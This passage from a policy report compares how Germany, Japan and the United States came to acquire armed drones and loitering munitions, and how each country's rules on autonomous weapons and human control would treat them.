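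His charge has some merit, because in 2022 the SPD accepted much of what the defense ministry had already offered. In its July 2020 report, the ministry had proposed requiring parliamentary consent and stationing crews near the fighting, and had rejected unlawful killings. The SPD's project group mainly made these conditions stricter and asked for more openness.

### Japan's long abstention

Japan also went without modern armed drones while the United States used them for two decades. From the late 1960s, some Japanese destroyers had carried an earlier armed drone called DASH, an American remote-controlled helicopter that dropped torpedoes on submarines. This task suited Japan's exclusively defensive policy. The Global Hawk, the large American drone that Japan chose in the 2010s, carries only sensors.

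Japan's policy changed on December 16, 2022, when the cabinet adopted a new National Security Strategy and a Defense Buildup Program. The program provided for attack drones to take over work from the army's attack helicopters. The government justified the wider buildup by citing China, North Korea and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and it valued uncrewed systems because they limit the loss of soldiers' lives.

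Japan's abstention from armed drones is weaker evidence of antimilitarism than Germany's. Japanese planners may never have proposed the drones because such weapons seemed offensive, but the planners also had little use for them. Japan had no troops under fire in Afghanistan. A war with China would be closer to the national defense case that Anja Dahlmann, a drone expert at SWP, described to Deutsche Welle in 2020, in which an enemy would probably contest the airspace and would quickly shoot down small, slow drones. In Germany, a defense minister asked for armed drones and politicians stopped him, which leaves much less doubt that the obstacle was political.

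### A survey on drone strikes

If public antimilitarism caused the delay in Germany, Germans might judge drone strikes differently from Americans. Alparone and colleagues tested this indirectly by surveying 5,485 people in three European countries: 1,083 in Poland and 1,139 in Germany in May 2022, a month after the German approval, and two samples of 1,678 and 1,585 in Italy later that year. They chose Germany because it is influential but usually refrains from using force.

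Every respondent read an invented news report in which al Qaeda had set up bases in Yemen and tried to bomb an airliner from the respondent's country. The researchers varied the government's plan at random. One group read that paratroopers would attack the bases, and another that drones would. Three more groups read that drones would attack and that no soldiers would be at risk. One of these three also read that drone strikes had often killed civilians, and another that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists. All respondents rated the plan from 1 (definitely should not go ahead) to 7 (definitely should).

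Across all samples, average support was slightly higher for drones (4.00) than for paratroopers (3.77). Telling people that no soldiers would be at risk raised support only to 4.06, although it clearly lowered their casualty estimates. The two legal and ethical warnings had larger effects, each reducing support by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Alparone and colleagues conclude that people in Germany, Italy and Poland prefer drones to troops, as Americans did in the earlier experiments that the researchers used as a model for their own. Their results do not quite support this for Germany, where the difference was not statistically significant. The preference came mainly from Poland and partly from the second Italian sample. The warnings did reduce support in Germany, as they had in the United States.

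The researchers suggest that the fear of losing soldiers may matter less to Europeans than to Americans, perhaps because of Vietnam and later American wars. They are right to treat this as tentative, because they had no American sample. One of the American experiments had also told everyone in its drone group that no soldiers would be at risk, so the effect of that information is unknown. The scenario was closer to the American strikes that German politicians had condemned than to the defense of a camp in Kunduz. Germans who were lukewarm about bombing Yemen may still have wanted armed drones to protect their own convoys.

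### What ended the delay

Antimilitarism very probably delayed Germany's decision to arm its drones but did not prevent it. It can't account for all of the nearly ten years between de Maizière's first calls and the approval, because German procurement is slow in general. In a June 2022 speech (Bundesregierung, *Bulletin Nr. 72-3*, 2022), the defense minister named the drones and the replacement of the Tornado fighter jet as decisions that Germany had dragged out for years. But bureaucracy does not explain why the SPD stopped a finished contract in December 2020, so at least the sixteen months after that were a political delay.

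Judging by the dates, the invasion of Ukraine played a smaller role in the approval than Bloomberg suggested when it presented the decision as part of the shift in defense policy that the war had triggered. The SPD's project group had accepted armed drones in October 2021, and the coalition agreement followed before the end of that year. The Heron TP was also poorly suited to countering Russia, as Dahlmann explained. The invasion probably sped up the vote and silenced those in the SPD who had reopened the question in December. Without it, they might have won another postponement, but anything more would have required breaking the coalition agreement.

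Norms did not change much either. In 2013 the SPD had demanded a parliamentary mandate, a human decision to fire, an end to extralegal killings and a ban on automated weapons, and its project group repeated these demands in 2021. The party had treated them as reasons to wait, but now treated them as conditions for going ahead. This fits the view of Sakaki and colleagues that politicians reinterpret old principles. It also passes the test for that view, because the new interpretation was public before the purchase and ruled out some uses. Party politics better explains the timing. In 2020 the SPD was a junior partner facing an election, and by the end of 2021 it was leading a government with the FDP, which had wanted armed drones all along.

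In Japan, where the decision came ten months after the invasion and cited it, threat explains the timing better.

Critics feared that armed drones would lead to autonomous weapons. In December 2022, the German government wrote in *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr* that it rejected fully autonomous weapons but that the Bundeswehr should in future have weapons with autonomous functions, under human control. It did not expect the first armed Heron TP to be ready until mid-2024. By February 2026, the budget committee had also approved loitering munitions, according to *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026). Germany did move in the direction the critics feared, but the war in Ukraine is a more likely cause of that shift than the 140 missiles for the leased Heron TP.

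## What do the three countries' own rules allow?

In a document from the end of 2022, the German government rejected fully autonomous weapons but said it wanted weapons with autonomous functions for the Bundeswehr. The weapons a country can buy depend on where it draws the line between the two. The United States has the most detailed public rules, even though Germany and Japan are the antimilitarist countries. Japan's rules are newer and narrower, and Germany has mostly promises that its governing parties made to each other.

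### The American directive

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive binds everyone in the Defense Department, but it is not a law, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, calls the January 2023 version the first major update.

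The central rule of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither this version nor the earlier one explains what "appropriate" means, as the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, pointed out when the revision appeared. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up such ambiguities. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, American diplomats had defended the word as flexible, arguing that the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances.

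The rule covers how engineers design a weapon and does not require anyone to approve each attack, so a commander's considered decision to launch may satisfy it.

Other parts of the text are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or get further input from the operator. The armed forces must test it in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Operators need a display they can understand and a clear way to switch functions on and off. A drone that roamed until it found something to hit would fail these requirements under any reading of "appropriate".

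The standard is still a military one, because the glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. It does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

The 2023 revision mostly added procedure. Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart, a set of ethical principles for AI and a new working group to help officials through the approval process. Advocates and experts told the magazine that the revision imposed no major new limits, and some welcomed it as a guide to getting a weapon approved.

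### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. It defines autonomous weapons in the usual way, and counts a weapon as autonomous even if somebody is watching and could stop it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or particular groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find possible targets, rank them, suggest them to the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. Semi-autonomous weapons go through the ordinary purchasing process.

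Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the weapons go to the troops. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, the officials must verify that the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

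A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. This rule is sensible for machine learning because a software update can change what a weapon recognizes as a target without altering any visible part. Somebody must still decide how much change is "substantial", which may be hard for a system that receives updates every few weeks.

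Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. The main exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. These systems may fire only at objects, such as missiles and drones. The 2023 version added the defense of uncrewed vehicles to the 2012 exemption. Jammers and other weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt.

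The American rules therefore make it easy to approve an automatic gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a destroyer, as does Japan's exclusively defensive policy. This weakens one of the predictions about Japan. If Japan accepts defensive autonomy early, its antimilitarism may have little to do with it, because the United States makes the same exception without any antimilitarist tradition.

The directive also excludes some classes of systems, including cyber weapons, unarmed platforms and mines. It does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so software that lists targets in a headquarters can greatly influence who dies without needing the three signatures.

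The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon outright or require that a person always be "in the loop", though journalists and campaigners have sometimes thought it did one or the other. Human Rights Watch argues that it facilitates the continued development of autonomous weapons, provided that developers follow existing law and the department's procedures and ethical principles. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the general rule on human judgment and the separate duty to have lawyers review the weapon still apply.

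It is hard to tell from outside how strict the review is in practice, or whether it has ever stopped a weapon. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson refused to comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### The push for speed in 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with very different priorities (Department of War, 2026). It directs the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He also told the department to treat moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", where an AI system does something other than what its users want.

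The strategy sets up seven projects with monthly progress reports. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use".

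The strategy does not mention Directive 3000.09, but parts of the strategy could affect how the directive works. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate when they slow fielding, and testing is the directive's most concrete safeguard. He also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. On a plain reading, the board could waive parts of the directive, which is not a statute. But the directive has its own waiver, which only the deputy secretary can grant, and the strategy does not resolve this conflict.

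The directive requires the first senior approval only at the start of formal development, after the early design work. The second comes before "fielding", which the directive defines to exclude tests, exercises and experiments. Hegseth prefers to give operators AI systems for continuous field experiments, and much of this could happen before either approval is due. The exclusion would not cover using an experimental weapon in combat.

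In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated June 5, 2026, the president gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September 3 deadline, so this section compares the 2023 text with German and Japanese rules.

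The memorandum gives some idea of the direction. It does not use the phrase "human judgment". It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A supervised autonomous weapon could easily meet the controllability requirement. Commanders remain accountable for respecting the law and civil liberties, and the update must respect the chain of command. The Pentagon could keep or drop the old phrase and still comply.

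The White House also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its attached guidance. The guidance had forbidden a short list of uses, such as removing people from critical steps in a decision to use nuclear weapons. The new memorandum has a classified annex, which may or may not contain a similar list.

Members of Congress noticed that much depended on a directive the Pentagon could rewrite alone. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how he would reduce the risk if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. A Senate committee then approved a defense bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House committee's version would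 extend the directive to mission planning, which would bring in much of the software that the directive now leaves out. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that extension a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

### Germany's coalition promises

Germany's position on autonomous weapons has rested largely on a sentence or two in coalition agreements, in which parties agree on a common program before forming a government. No court enforces these agreements, and they lapse when the coalition ends.

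In 2018 the Christian Democrats and the SPD rejected autonomous weapons "removed from human control" and wanted to outlaw them worldwide. In 2021 the SPD, the Greens and the FDP rejected "lethal" autonomous weapons that are "completely" removed from human control, and promised to work actively for an international ban. They sounded keener on a ban, but the two added words narrow the class of weapons they rejected. A weapon whose crew chooses the area and hour of an attack, for example, is arguably not completely removed from human control. The negotiators may not have meant to narrow anything, since "lethal autonomous weapons systems" is the UN's term.

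The 2025 coalition agreement between the Christian Democrats and the SPD appears to drop the promise. It commits the parties to bringing more new technology into the Bundeswehr, including AI and uncrewed systems, some of them capable of carrying weapons. The same parties signed the 2018 agreement, so a change of partners cannot explain the difference. The war in Ukraine is the most likely reason, though the SPD was also weaker in 2025 than in 2018. Leaving out the promise does not reverse it, and Germany can still support international rules.

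Germany's military and government papers only partly clarify what its rules allow. The federal AI strategy of 2018 contained almost nothing on the armed forces. A year later, the army's development office published a position paper on AI in land forces, which discussed uses such as reconnaissance, command and logistics, and took the government's rejection of lethal autonomous weapons as given. The statement of December 2022 did not specify how much human control is enough.

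Unlike the American directive, none of these papers specifies how German officials should distinguish an autonomous weapon from a semi-autonomous one, which weapons need special approval, or who must give it. The ministry may have internal instructions that do, but they are not public.

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to review whether a new weapon would break international law. Germany and Japan have both joined the protocol, and the German defense ministry has an internal regulation for such reviews. The United States has not joined, but the Pentagon reviews the legality of weapons under its own policy. A highly autonomous weapon can pass these reviews if its users can aim it at military targets and limit the harm to civilians.

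The more distinctive German checks are political. The ministry must submit contracts worth more than €25 million to the Bundestag's budget committee, and armed missions abroad need a mandate from the Bundestag. In the dispute over the Heron TP, these powers gave opponents a chance to delay the weapon and attach conditions to it. But they depend on members of parliament caring about a particular purchase. The committees wrote their April 2022 conditions for armed drones flown by a crew, and those conditions do not clearly cover a loitering munition that chooses its own target.

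This partly supports the refined cultural prediction, in which Germany ties the use of force to parliament. But the arrangement is decades older than military AI, and parliament may never learn how an approved munition's software picks a target unless a member asks.

### Japan's policy and guidelines

Japan's defense ministry published its first basic policy on AI in July 2024. The policy has seven priority areas: detecting and identifying targets, collecting and analyzing intelligence, command and control, logistics, uncrewed systems, cybersecurity and office work. The ministry argued for AI partly because Japan's population is shrinking and aging, and the Self-Defense Forces cannot expect to find more recruits. Under the policy, AI supports human judgment, and people must stay involved in its use.

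In June 2025, the ministry issued more specific guidelines for AI in the research and development of defense equipment. Officials first classify each project as high-risk or low-risk, depending on how much the AI affects the equipment's destructive power. High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review that covers international humanitarian law, Japanese law and how people are involved. A project for a fully autonomous lethal weapon cannot pass, in keeping with Japan's pledge at the UN not to develop such weapons. A technical review then covers issues such as bias, transparency, reliability, safety and whether operators will understand the system.

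Much of this resembles the American approach. The Pentagon's ethical principles, which the 2023 directive incorporates, also call for AI that is traceable and reliable and for deliberate steps to reduce bias. Japan may have borrowed from its ally, and common standards would make it easier to develop equipment together. But any two groups of engineers asked to make military AI safe might also write similar lists.

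The American directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target and then exempts some defensive uses, whereas the Japanese guidelines start from the AI's effect on destruction. A program that identifies targets but leaves the choice to an officer is at most semi-autonomous under the American directive and needs no senior review, but it could well count as high-risk under the Japanese guidelines. Japan's rules may therefore be stricter for AI that advises people whom to attack.

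The Japanese rules are also narrower because they are guidelines for research and development, whereas the American directive covers a weapon from design through purchase to its use by commanders. It is less clear how far the Japanese review covers finished weapons that the Self-Defense Forces buy abroad. This is a rather large gap, because a ministry that needed a drone quickly could buy a foreign one sooner than it could develop its own.

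Japan's older limit on offensive weapons still applies, but it has loosened. In its 2022 National Security Strategy, the cabinet accepted "counterstrike capabilities", meaning weapons that can hit military targets on an attacker's territory, and held that they fit within the exclusively defensive policy. That reading makes a longer-range armed drone much easier to justify. Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae announced in October 2025 that her government would revise the strategy and the two defense documents below it by the end of 2026. These documents set goals and purchases, so a revision could add many more drones without changing how their software is reviewed.

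### One munition under three sets of rules

Suppose a crew sends a loitering munition toward a wooded area ten kilometers across, where they expect enemy artillery. The munition compares its camera images with stored images of one type of self-propelled gun, picks a match and dives into it. The enemy is jamming the radio link, so nobody can approve the attack or stop it.

Under the American directive, this munition is an autonomous weapon because the crew has chosen only a type of target, which does not count as selecting one. In the glossary, a "specific target group" means something like a particular formation of tanks, and a particular model of tank is expressly too general. The defensive exemptions don't apply, since the munition searches for artillery and does not protect a base or ship from incoming fire. It would need both senior approvals or a waiver.

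The reviewers would probably spend much of their time on the lost radio link. The directive does not require constant contact with an operator, but the ethical principles call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The developer might answer that the munition stays inside its ten kilometers and crashes harmlessly after 30 minutes if it finds nothing. The reviewers would also need evidence that the software can tell the gun from a tractor or a burned-out wreck. If the evidence convinced them, the rules would allow them to approve the weapon.

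If a reconnaissance drone has already shown the crew six guns in a clearing, and the crew launches the munition at those six, the same munition can count as semi-autonomous. The directive puts homing weapons that lock on after launch in this category, provided that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The munition needs no senior review if the armed forces intend to use it only in this way.

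The way a military intends to use a weapon can change faster than the weapon itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the armed forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous that could operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy prevent this. The directive makes commanders responsible for not using them autonomously without approval. But in a war in which jamming defeats all other drones, commanders would be strongly tempted to use these weapons' full abilities.

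In Germany, the answer depends on which text one uses. Under the 2018 wording, a munition that nobody can recall is plausibly "removed from human control" once it is in the air. Under the 2021 wording, it may not be "completely" removed, because people chose the place, time and type of target. The 2022 statement requires human control. A minister could argue that a careful launch provides it, a critic could reply that control requires the power to stop the attack, and no public rule settles the argument. The ministry's lawyers would check the munition against IHL, the budget committee would vote on the contract if it were large enough, and a mission abroad would need a mandate, but none of these steps requires anyone to decide whether the weapon is too autonomous.

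Japan's defense ministry would have to decide that if it developed the munition itself. The AI chooses what to destroy, so the project would almost certainly be high-risk, and the legal and policy review would depend on whether the crew's decisions before launch amount to sufficient human involvement. If the reviewers decided they did not, they would have to stop the project or send it back for changes, such as adding a setting that requires a person to confirm the target. If Japan bought the munition from a foreign company, the June 2025 guidelines might not apply in the same way, and the weapon's range and purpose could attract more attention than its software.

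The result also depends on the target. Harpy dives into radars, and a German or Japanese official could argue that a weapon against equipment is not a "lethal" autonomous weapon, although the radar may well have a crew. That argument would fail under the American directive, which covers both lethal and non-lethal force and exempts attacks on equipment only in the cases it lists.

### How much the prohibitions differ

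All three countries' rules could allow the munition in the woods, at least if its makers limit the time and area in which it operates and the officials in charge accept a careful launch as human involvement. The rules differ most clearly in whether they forbid lethal weapons that act with no meaningful human involvement. Japan's guidelines would stop the ministry from developing one. German coalitions rejected such weapons in 2018 and 2021 but never turned the rejection into a public rule for the armed forces. The American directive forbids no category of weapon, but it requires that weapons allow an "appropriate" level of human judgment, and officials would struggle to explain how a weapon that allows none meets that requirement.

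This difference is small, because few armed forces want a weapon that nobody directs. Commanders want to choose where and when a weapon attacks, for military reasons as much as moral ones. The disputed cases are weapons such as loitering munitions, where people make the early decisions and software makes the last one. For these weapons, the differences are mostly in language and procedure. German governments have used the stricter phrase "human control". The Pentagon prefers "human judgment" but has published far more about what its officials must check.

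Japan's rules are somewhat stricter on paper than those of the United States, at least for weapons Japan develops itself, while Germany's are stricter mainly in tone. This gives limited support to the simple cultural prediction that both countries would have stricter national rules than the United States. The order of events also fits badly with the expectation that an antimilitarist country would write rules before buying and a country confident in technology would buy first. The United States issued its directive in 2012, thirteen years before the Japanese guidelines, and the Bundestag's budget committee approved loitering munitions when Germany had no public equivalent of either document.

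The American record is a weaker counterexample than it seems from the dates. The United States already had weapons with automatic modes, such as the Patriot air defense system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003. A country that has such weapons and plans to acquire more has practical reasons to write rules for them. Developers need to know what they may build, and commanders need weapons that do not attack their own side. Detailed rules can therefore be a sign that a country intends to have autonomous weapons, since a country that expects to own almost none may need only a short statement of disapproval.

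How easily each government can loosen its rules may matter more than the rules' current wording. A few officials can rewrite the American directive, and in 2026 they had orders to do so within three months. The Japanese ministry can revise its own guidelines, and a new German coalition needs only to leave a sentence out of its coalition agreement. If Congress passes the Senate committee's provision, the United States would apparently be the only one of the three to require human judgment over autonomous weapons by statute.

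## What have the three countries bought and used?

Germany ordered its first loitering munitions in February 2026, before its government had published a rule for approving such weapons. Japan is building a coastal defense out of uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles. The Pentagon has asked Congress for about as much money for uncrewed systems as Japan's defense ministry has requested for all its forces. If antimilitarism governs purchases, Germany and Japan should buy armed and autonomous systems later than the United States and in smaller numbers. Both do, but relative to its budget, Japan's spending on them is not far behind that of the United States.

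### Germany's budgets since 2022

On February 27, 2022, three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Chancellor Scholz promised the Bundeswehr new capabilities in his *Zeitenwende* (turning point) speech. The Bundestag then let the government borrow €100 billion for a special fund outside the ordinary budget. By the end of 2024 the government had committed about 82 percent of the fund, according to a Bundestag document on the shortfall, and the constitutional limit on borrowing left little room for more. In March 2025 parliament changed that limit by a two-thirds majority, so that defense spending above 1 percent of GDP no longer counts toward it.

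The budgets grew quickly after that. Germany allocated €108 billion to the Bundeswehr in 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Germany's Zeitenwende Faces Cultural Limits* (2026). The figure for 2027 is €139.4 billion, equivalent to a quarter of planned federal spending. Hausding (2026), in *Deutlicher Anstieg bei den Verteidigungsausgaben*, calls that amount the highest since the end of the Cold War. The Bundestag passed the budget on November 27, 2026, according to taz's *Höchststand bei Verteidigungsausgaben* (2026).

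The increase from 2026 to 2027 is (139.4 − 108) ÷ 108, or 29 percent. The 2026 figure includes money from the special fund. The 2027 figure may not, in which case the actual increase is larger.

### Parliament and the loitering munitions

On February 25, 2026, the Bundestag's budget committee approved first orders worth €268 million each for two munitions, the HX-2 from Helsing and the Virtus from Stark Defence (Defense News, 2026). Both companies are German startups, and both munitions are for the armored brigade that Germany is stationing in Lithuania to deter Russia.

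The defense ministry had wanted room for much larger orders. Its plan would have let the Helsing contract grow to €1.46 billion and the Stark contract to €2.86 billion, according to DroneXL (2026). The committee capped each contract at €1 billion, which limits the total to less than half of the planned €4.32 billion. Orders above the cap need a new vote, according to Security.Table's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026).

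The ministry also planned to save time by training soldiers on the munitions while it was still testing them. Committee members thought this was risky and demanded regular progress reports. The contracts let the government withdraw if a munition fails its qualification tests.

In April the committee added a third supplier, the arms company Rheinmetall, with a first order of about €298 million. *Berlin approves defence initiatives as domestic industry receives drone and frigate deals* (Müller, 2026) cites a newspaper report that this contract could reach €2.4 billion. But Andreas Schwarz, who handles the defense budget for the SPD, had said in February that Rheinmetall would get the same spending plan as the two startups, so it is unclear how much of the €2.4 billion the ministry could spend without asking the committee again.

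The three first orders come to 268 + 268 + 298 = €834 million.

Parliament's conditions of April 2022 restricted when and how crews could use the armed Heron TP. According to Defense News and DroneXL, its 2026 conditions for these contracts instead concern money, progress and technical quality. The objections had also changed. Jeanne Dillschneider of the Greens criticized the Stark contract because the American investor Peter Thiel, who in her view openly rejects democracy, owns part of the company. Defense Minister Boris Pistorius replied that Thiel's share was below 10 percent and gave him no insight into the business.

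The committee also voted quickly, fifteen days after DroneXL reported the ministry's plan on February 10. The decade of argument over the Heron TP had already settled whether German drones could carry weapons at all, so comparing the fifteen days with that whole decade would be unfair. Still, a loitering munition is closer than the Heron TP to the autonomous weapons that the SPD feared in 2013, and this time the SPD did not ask for a long debate. Schwarz told Defense News that Germany had to "adapt to the realities that exist in the world".

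The ministry chose three German manufacturers, which fits badly with the prediction that Germany would prefer joint programs because its strategic culture favors acting with partners. Partners become involved later, through the brigade in Lithuania and through Ukraine, for which Germany recently pledged to finance another 50,000 attack drones and 15,000 interceptor drones.

Germany is also buying purely defensive drones. In October 2026 the budget committee approved a contract for drones that catch other drones in a net, according to CPM Defence Network's *Haushaltsausschuss billigt 4 Rüstungsvorhaben* (2026).

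### Who decides when the radio link breaks

In normal operation, a human operator supervises the German munitions from a safe distance. The munition's software analyzes the sensor data and proposes targets, and the operator clears the attack. The defense journalist Wiegold (2026) writes in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen* that the software does much of the finding and assigning of targets, and that the operator only confirms the steps.

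A lost connection is the harder case, and it is likely in any war with Russia because both sides in Ukraine jam radio signals. Monroy (2026), a critic of the purchase, writes in *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law* that the HX-2 can reportedly recognize and attack targets after losing contact. Stark describes the Virtus as built for autonomous operation with AI target recognition, and Rheinmetall's FV-014 follows automated routines when the connection fails.

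In November 2026 the brigade tested about 100 Virtus and HX-2 munitions, filled with plaster instead of explosives, at a training area in Lithuania 20 kilometers from Belarus. Reconnaissance drones found tanks on the range and supplied the target data, and AI software reportedly helped assign munitions to the tanks. The munitions then dived onto the tanks.

In the same week, a legal study by the Bundestag's research service became public. A member of the Left Party had commissioned it, and Monroy and Wiegold drew nearly opposite conclusions from it. Monroy stresses a passage according to which armed forces cannot at present lawfully use software to identify and select targets without human intervention, because algorithms lack the understanding of context needed to decide whether a person or object is a legitimate target. He concludes that the German munitions are in a legal gray area.

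Wiegold answers that the study is about autonomous weapons in general, and that its findings are fairly favorable to the German munitions. He quotes the finding that the law does not prescribe which decisions a person must take part in, so long as the attack as a whole complies with international humanitarian law. He also cites Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, who sees no problem of control if soldiers use the munitions correctly. Wiegold discloses that he and Sauer host a podcast together.

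Both quote the study fairly. Much of their disagreement disappears once one looks at its conditions for weapons that have lost contact, which the researchers collected from the legal debate:

- The weapon attacks a particular target that people identified beforehand, and does not look for anything that matches a general profile.
- It operates only within a very small area and for a very short time.
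- It switches itself off or returns when the time runs out or it leaves the area.
- Its behavior stays predictable when sensors fail or conditions change.

A munition that loses contact on its way to one of the tanks in the Lithuanian exercise could meet these conditions. One that searches ten kilometers of woods for any gun of a certain type would fail the first condition. The FV-014 can fly long enough for either attack, since it stays in the air for 70 minutes and has a range of up to 100 kilometers, according to Janes (2026). Whether it meets the conditions depends on how the army programs it and which attacks commanders permit.

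The ministry began to set a standard for this in August 2026, when it published an AI concept for the Bundeswehr that makes "context-dependent human control" the criterion. How much control a weapon needs then depends on where and in what surroundings AI is steering it. This is more of a public standard than the coalition agreements gave, but it sounds much like the American argument that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the situation. A month later, Eckert (2026) reported in *Autonome Waffen* that the German government considers the use of weapons without human involvement possible in principle.

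### Japan's coastal drones

Japan adopted its current spending plan in December 2022, along with the National Security Strategy in which it accepted counterstrike weapons. The plan provides about ¥43 trillion over five years and is meant to raise defense spending to 2 percent of GDP by 2027, according to The Japan Times (2025).

Japan's main uncrewed program is SHIELD, short for Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense. Army Recognition describes it as a network of uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles that all three branches of the Self-Defense Forces will share. It is meant to confuse an approaching fleet's sensors, make the fleet spread its missiles over many cheap targets, and force the attacker to spend far more than the defender. The defense ministry wants to establish SHIELD in fiscal 2027, which begins that April, to protect the southwestern islands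 near Taiwan.

In August 2025 Japan's Ministry of Defense requested ¥312.8 billion for all uncrewed systems in fiscal 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before. This included ¥128.7 billion for SHIELD. The final budget provided ¥100.1 billion to establish SHIELD, 22 percent less than requested, according to a March 2026 briefing (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2026). The ministry justified the program by citing both Japan's falling population and the kind of fighting it expects.

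The request for fiscal 2027 is more ambitious in tone, and the ministry wants to use uncrewed systems more than any other organization in the world, according to Shephard Media's *Japan's FY2027 budget bets on stand-off systems to offset demographic decline*. The largest known uncrewed item is ¥292.2 billion for 17 SeaGuardians, American aircraft that patrol the sea for many hours with radar and cameras. This is more than twice what the ministry requested for all of SHIELD a year earlier. The ministry also plans to buy ship-launched attack drones and the V-BAT, a smaller drone from the American company Shield AI, according to Defence Leaders' *Japan Seeks Record $55.6B Defence Budget, Bets Big on Drones*.

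Most of this suits the exclusively defensive policy. A SeaGuardian on patrol finds ships for other forces to attack, and a swarm that defends a beach can hardly threaten a distant capital. The new long-range antiship and hypersonic missiles in the same request strain the policy much more, whether or not they use AI. Looking only at uncrewed systems would make Japan's buildup seem more defensive than it is.

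It is less clear how autonomous SHIELD's drones will be. A network that must respond to many ships and missiles at once is difficult to run with one operator per drone, so the ministry has a strong reason to automate. Its June 2025 guidelines may not fully cover the drones it buys from American companies.

### American requests and a new command

In 2023 the United States began its own program for cheap drones, the Replicator initiative. The Biden administration meant to field thousands of them quickly to counter China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. By 2025 Replicator was "limping along", according to an opinion article in Defense One (2026). Members of Congress criticized its slow progress, and it had neither a permanent office nor steady funding. Late that year the Pentagon dissolved it into a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

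DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. DefenseScoop (2026) found in the budget documents that the administration requested up to $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027. That is 242 times as much, and it may be the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

Comparing the two DAWG figures exaggerates the growth, because some of the money in the request would previously have appeared in the budgets of the Army, Navy and Air Force. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" all uncrewed efforts, including purchases, training, operations and maintenance.

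Congress also has to provide the money. The administration requested most of it through a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Breaking Defense's *'Truly concerns me'* (2026) reported that in September 2026 DAWG's director said he did not know whether the money would come and warned that a funding gap could kill the program's momentum. By then Germany had signed up suppliers for a much smaller program, while Congress had not yet approved most of the American money.

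On September 30, 2026, U.S. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programs under one four-star officer. An internal memo of November 30 sets October 1, 2027 as the date for it to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new command of this rank needs a law, but the Pentagon has not waited for Congress to pass one. Officials planned to consult Congress by the end of December, but according to the memo, the defense secretary could delegate the powers he already has if no law came. Each branch of the armed forces will set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

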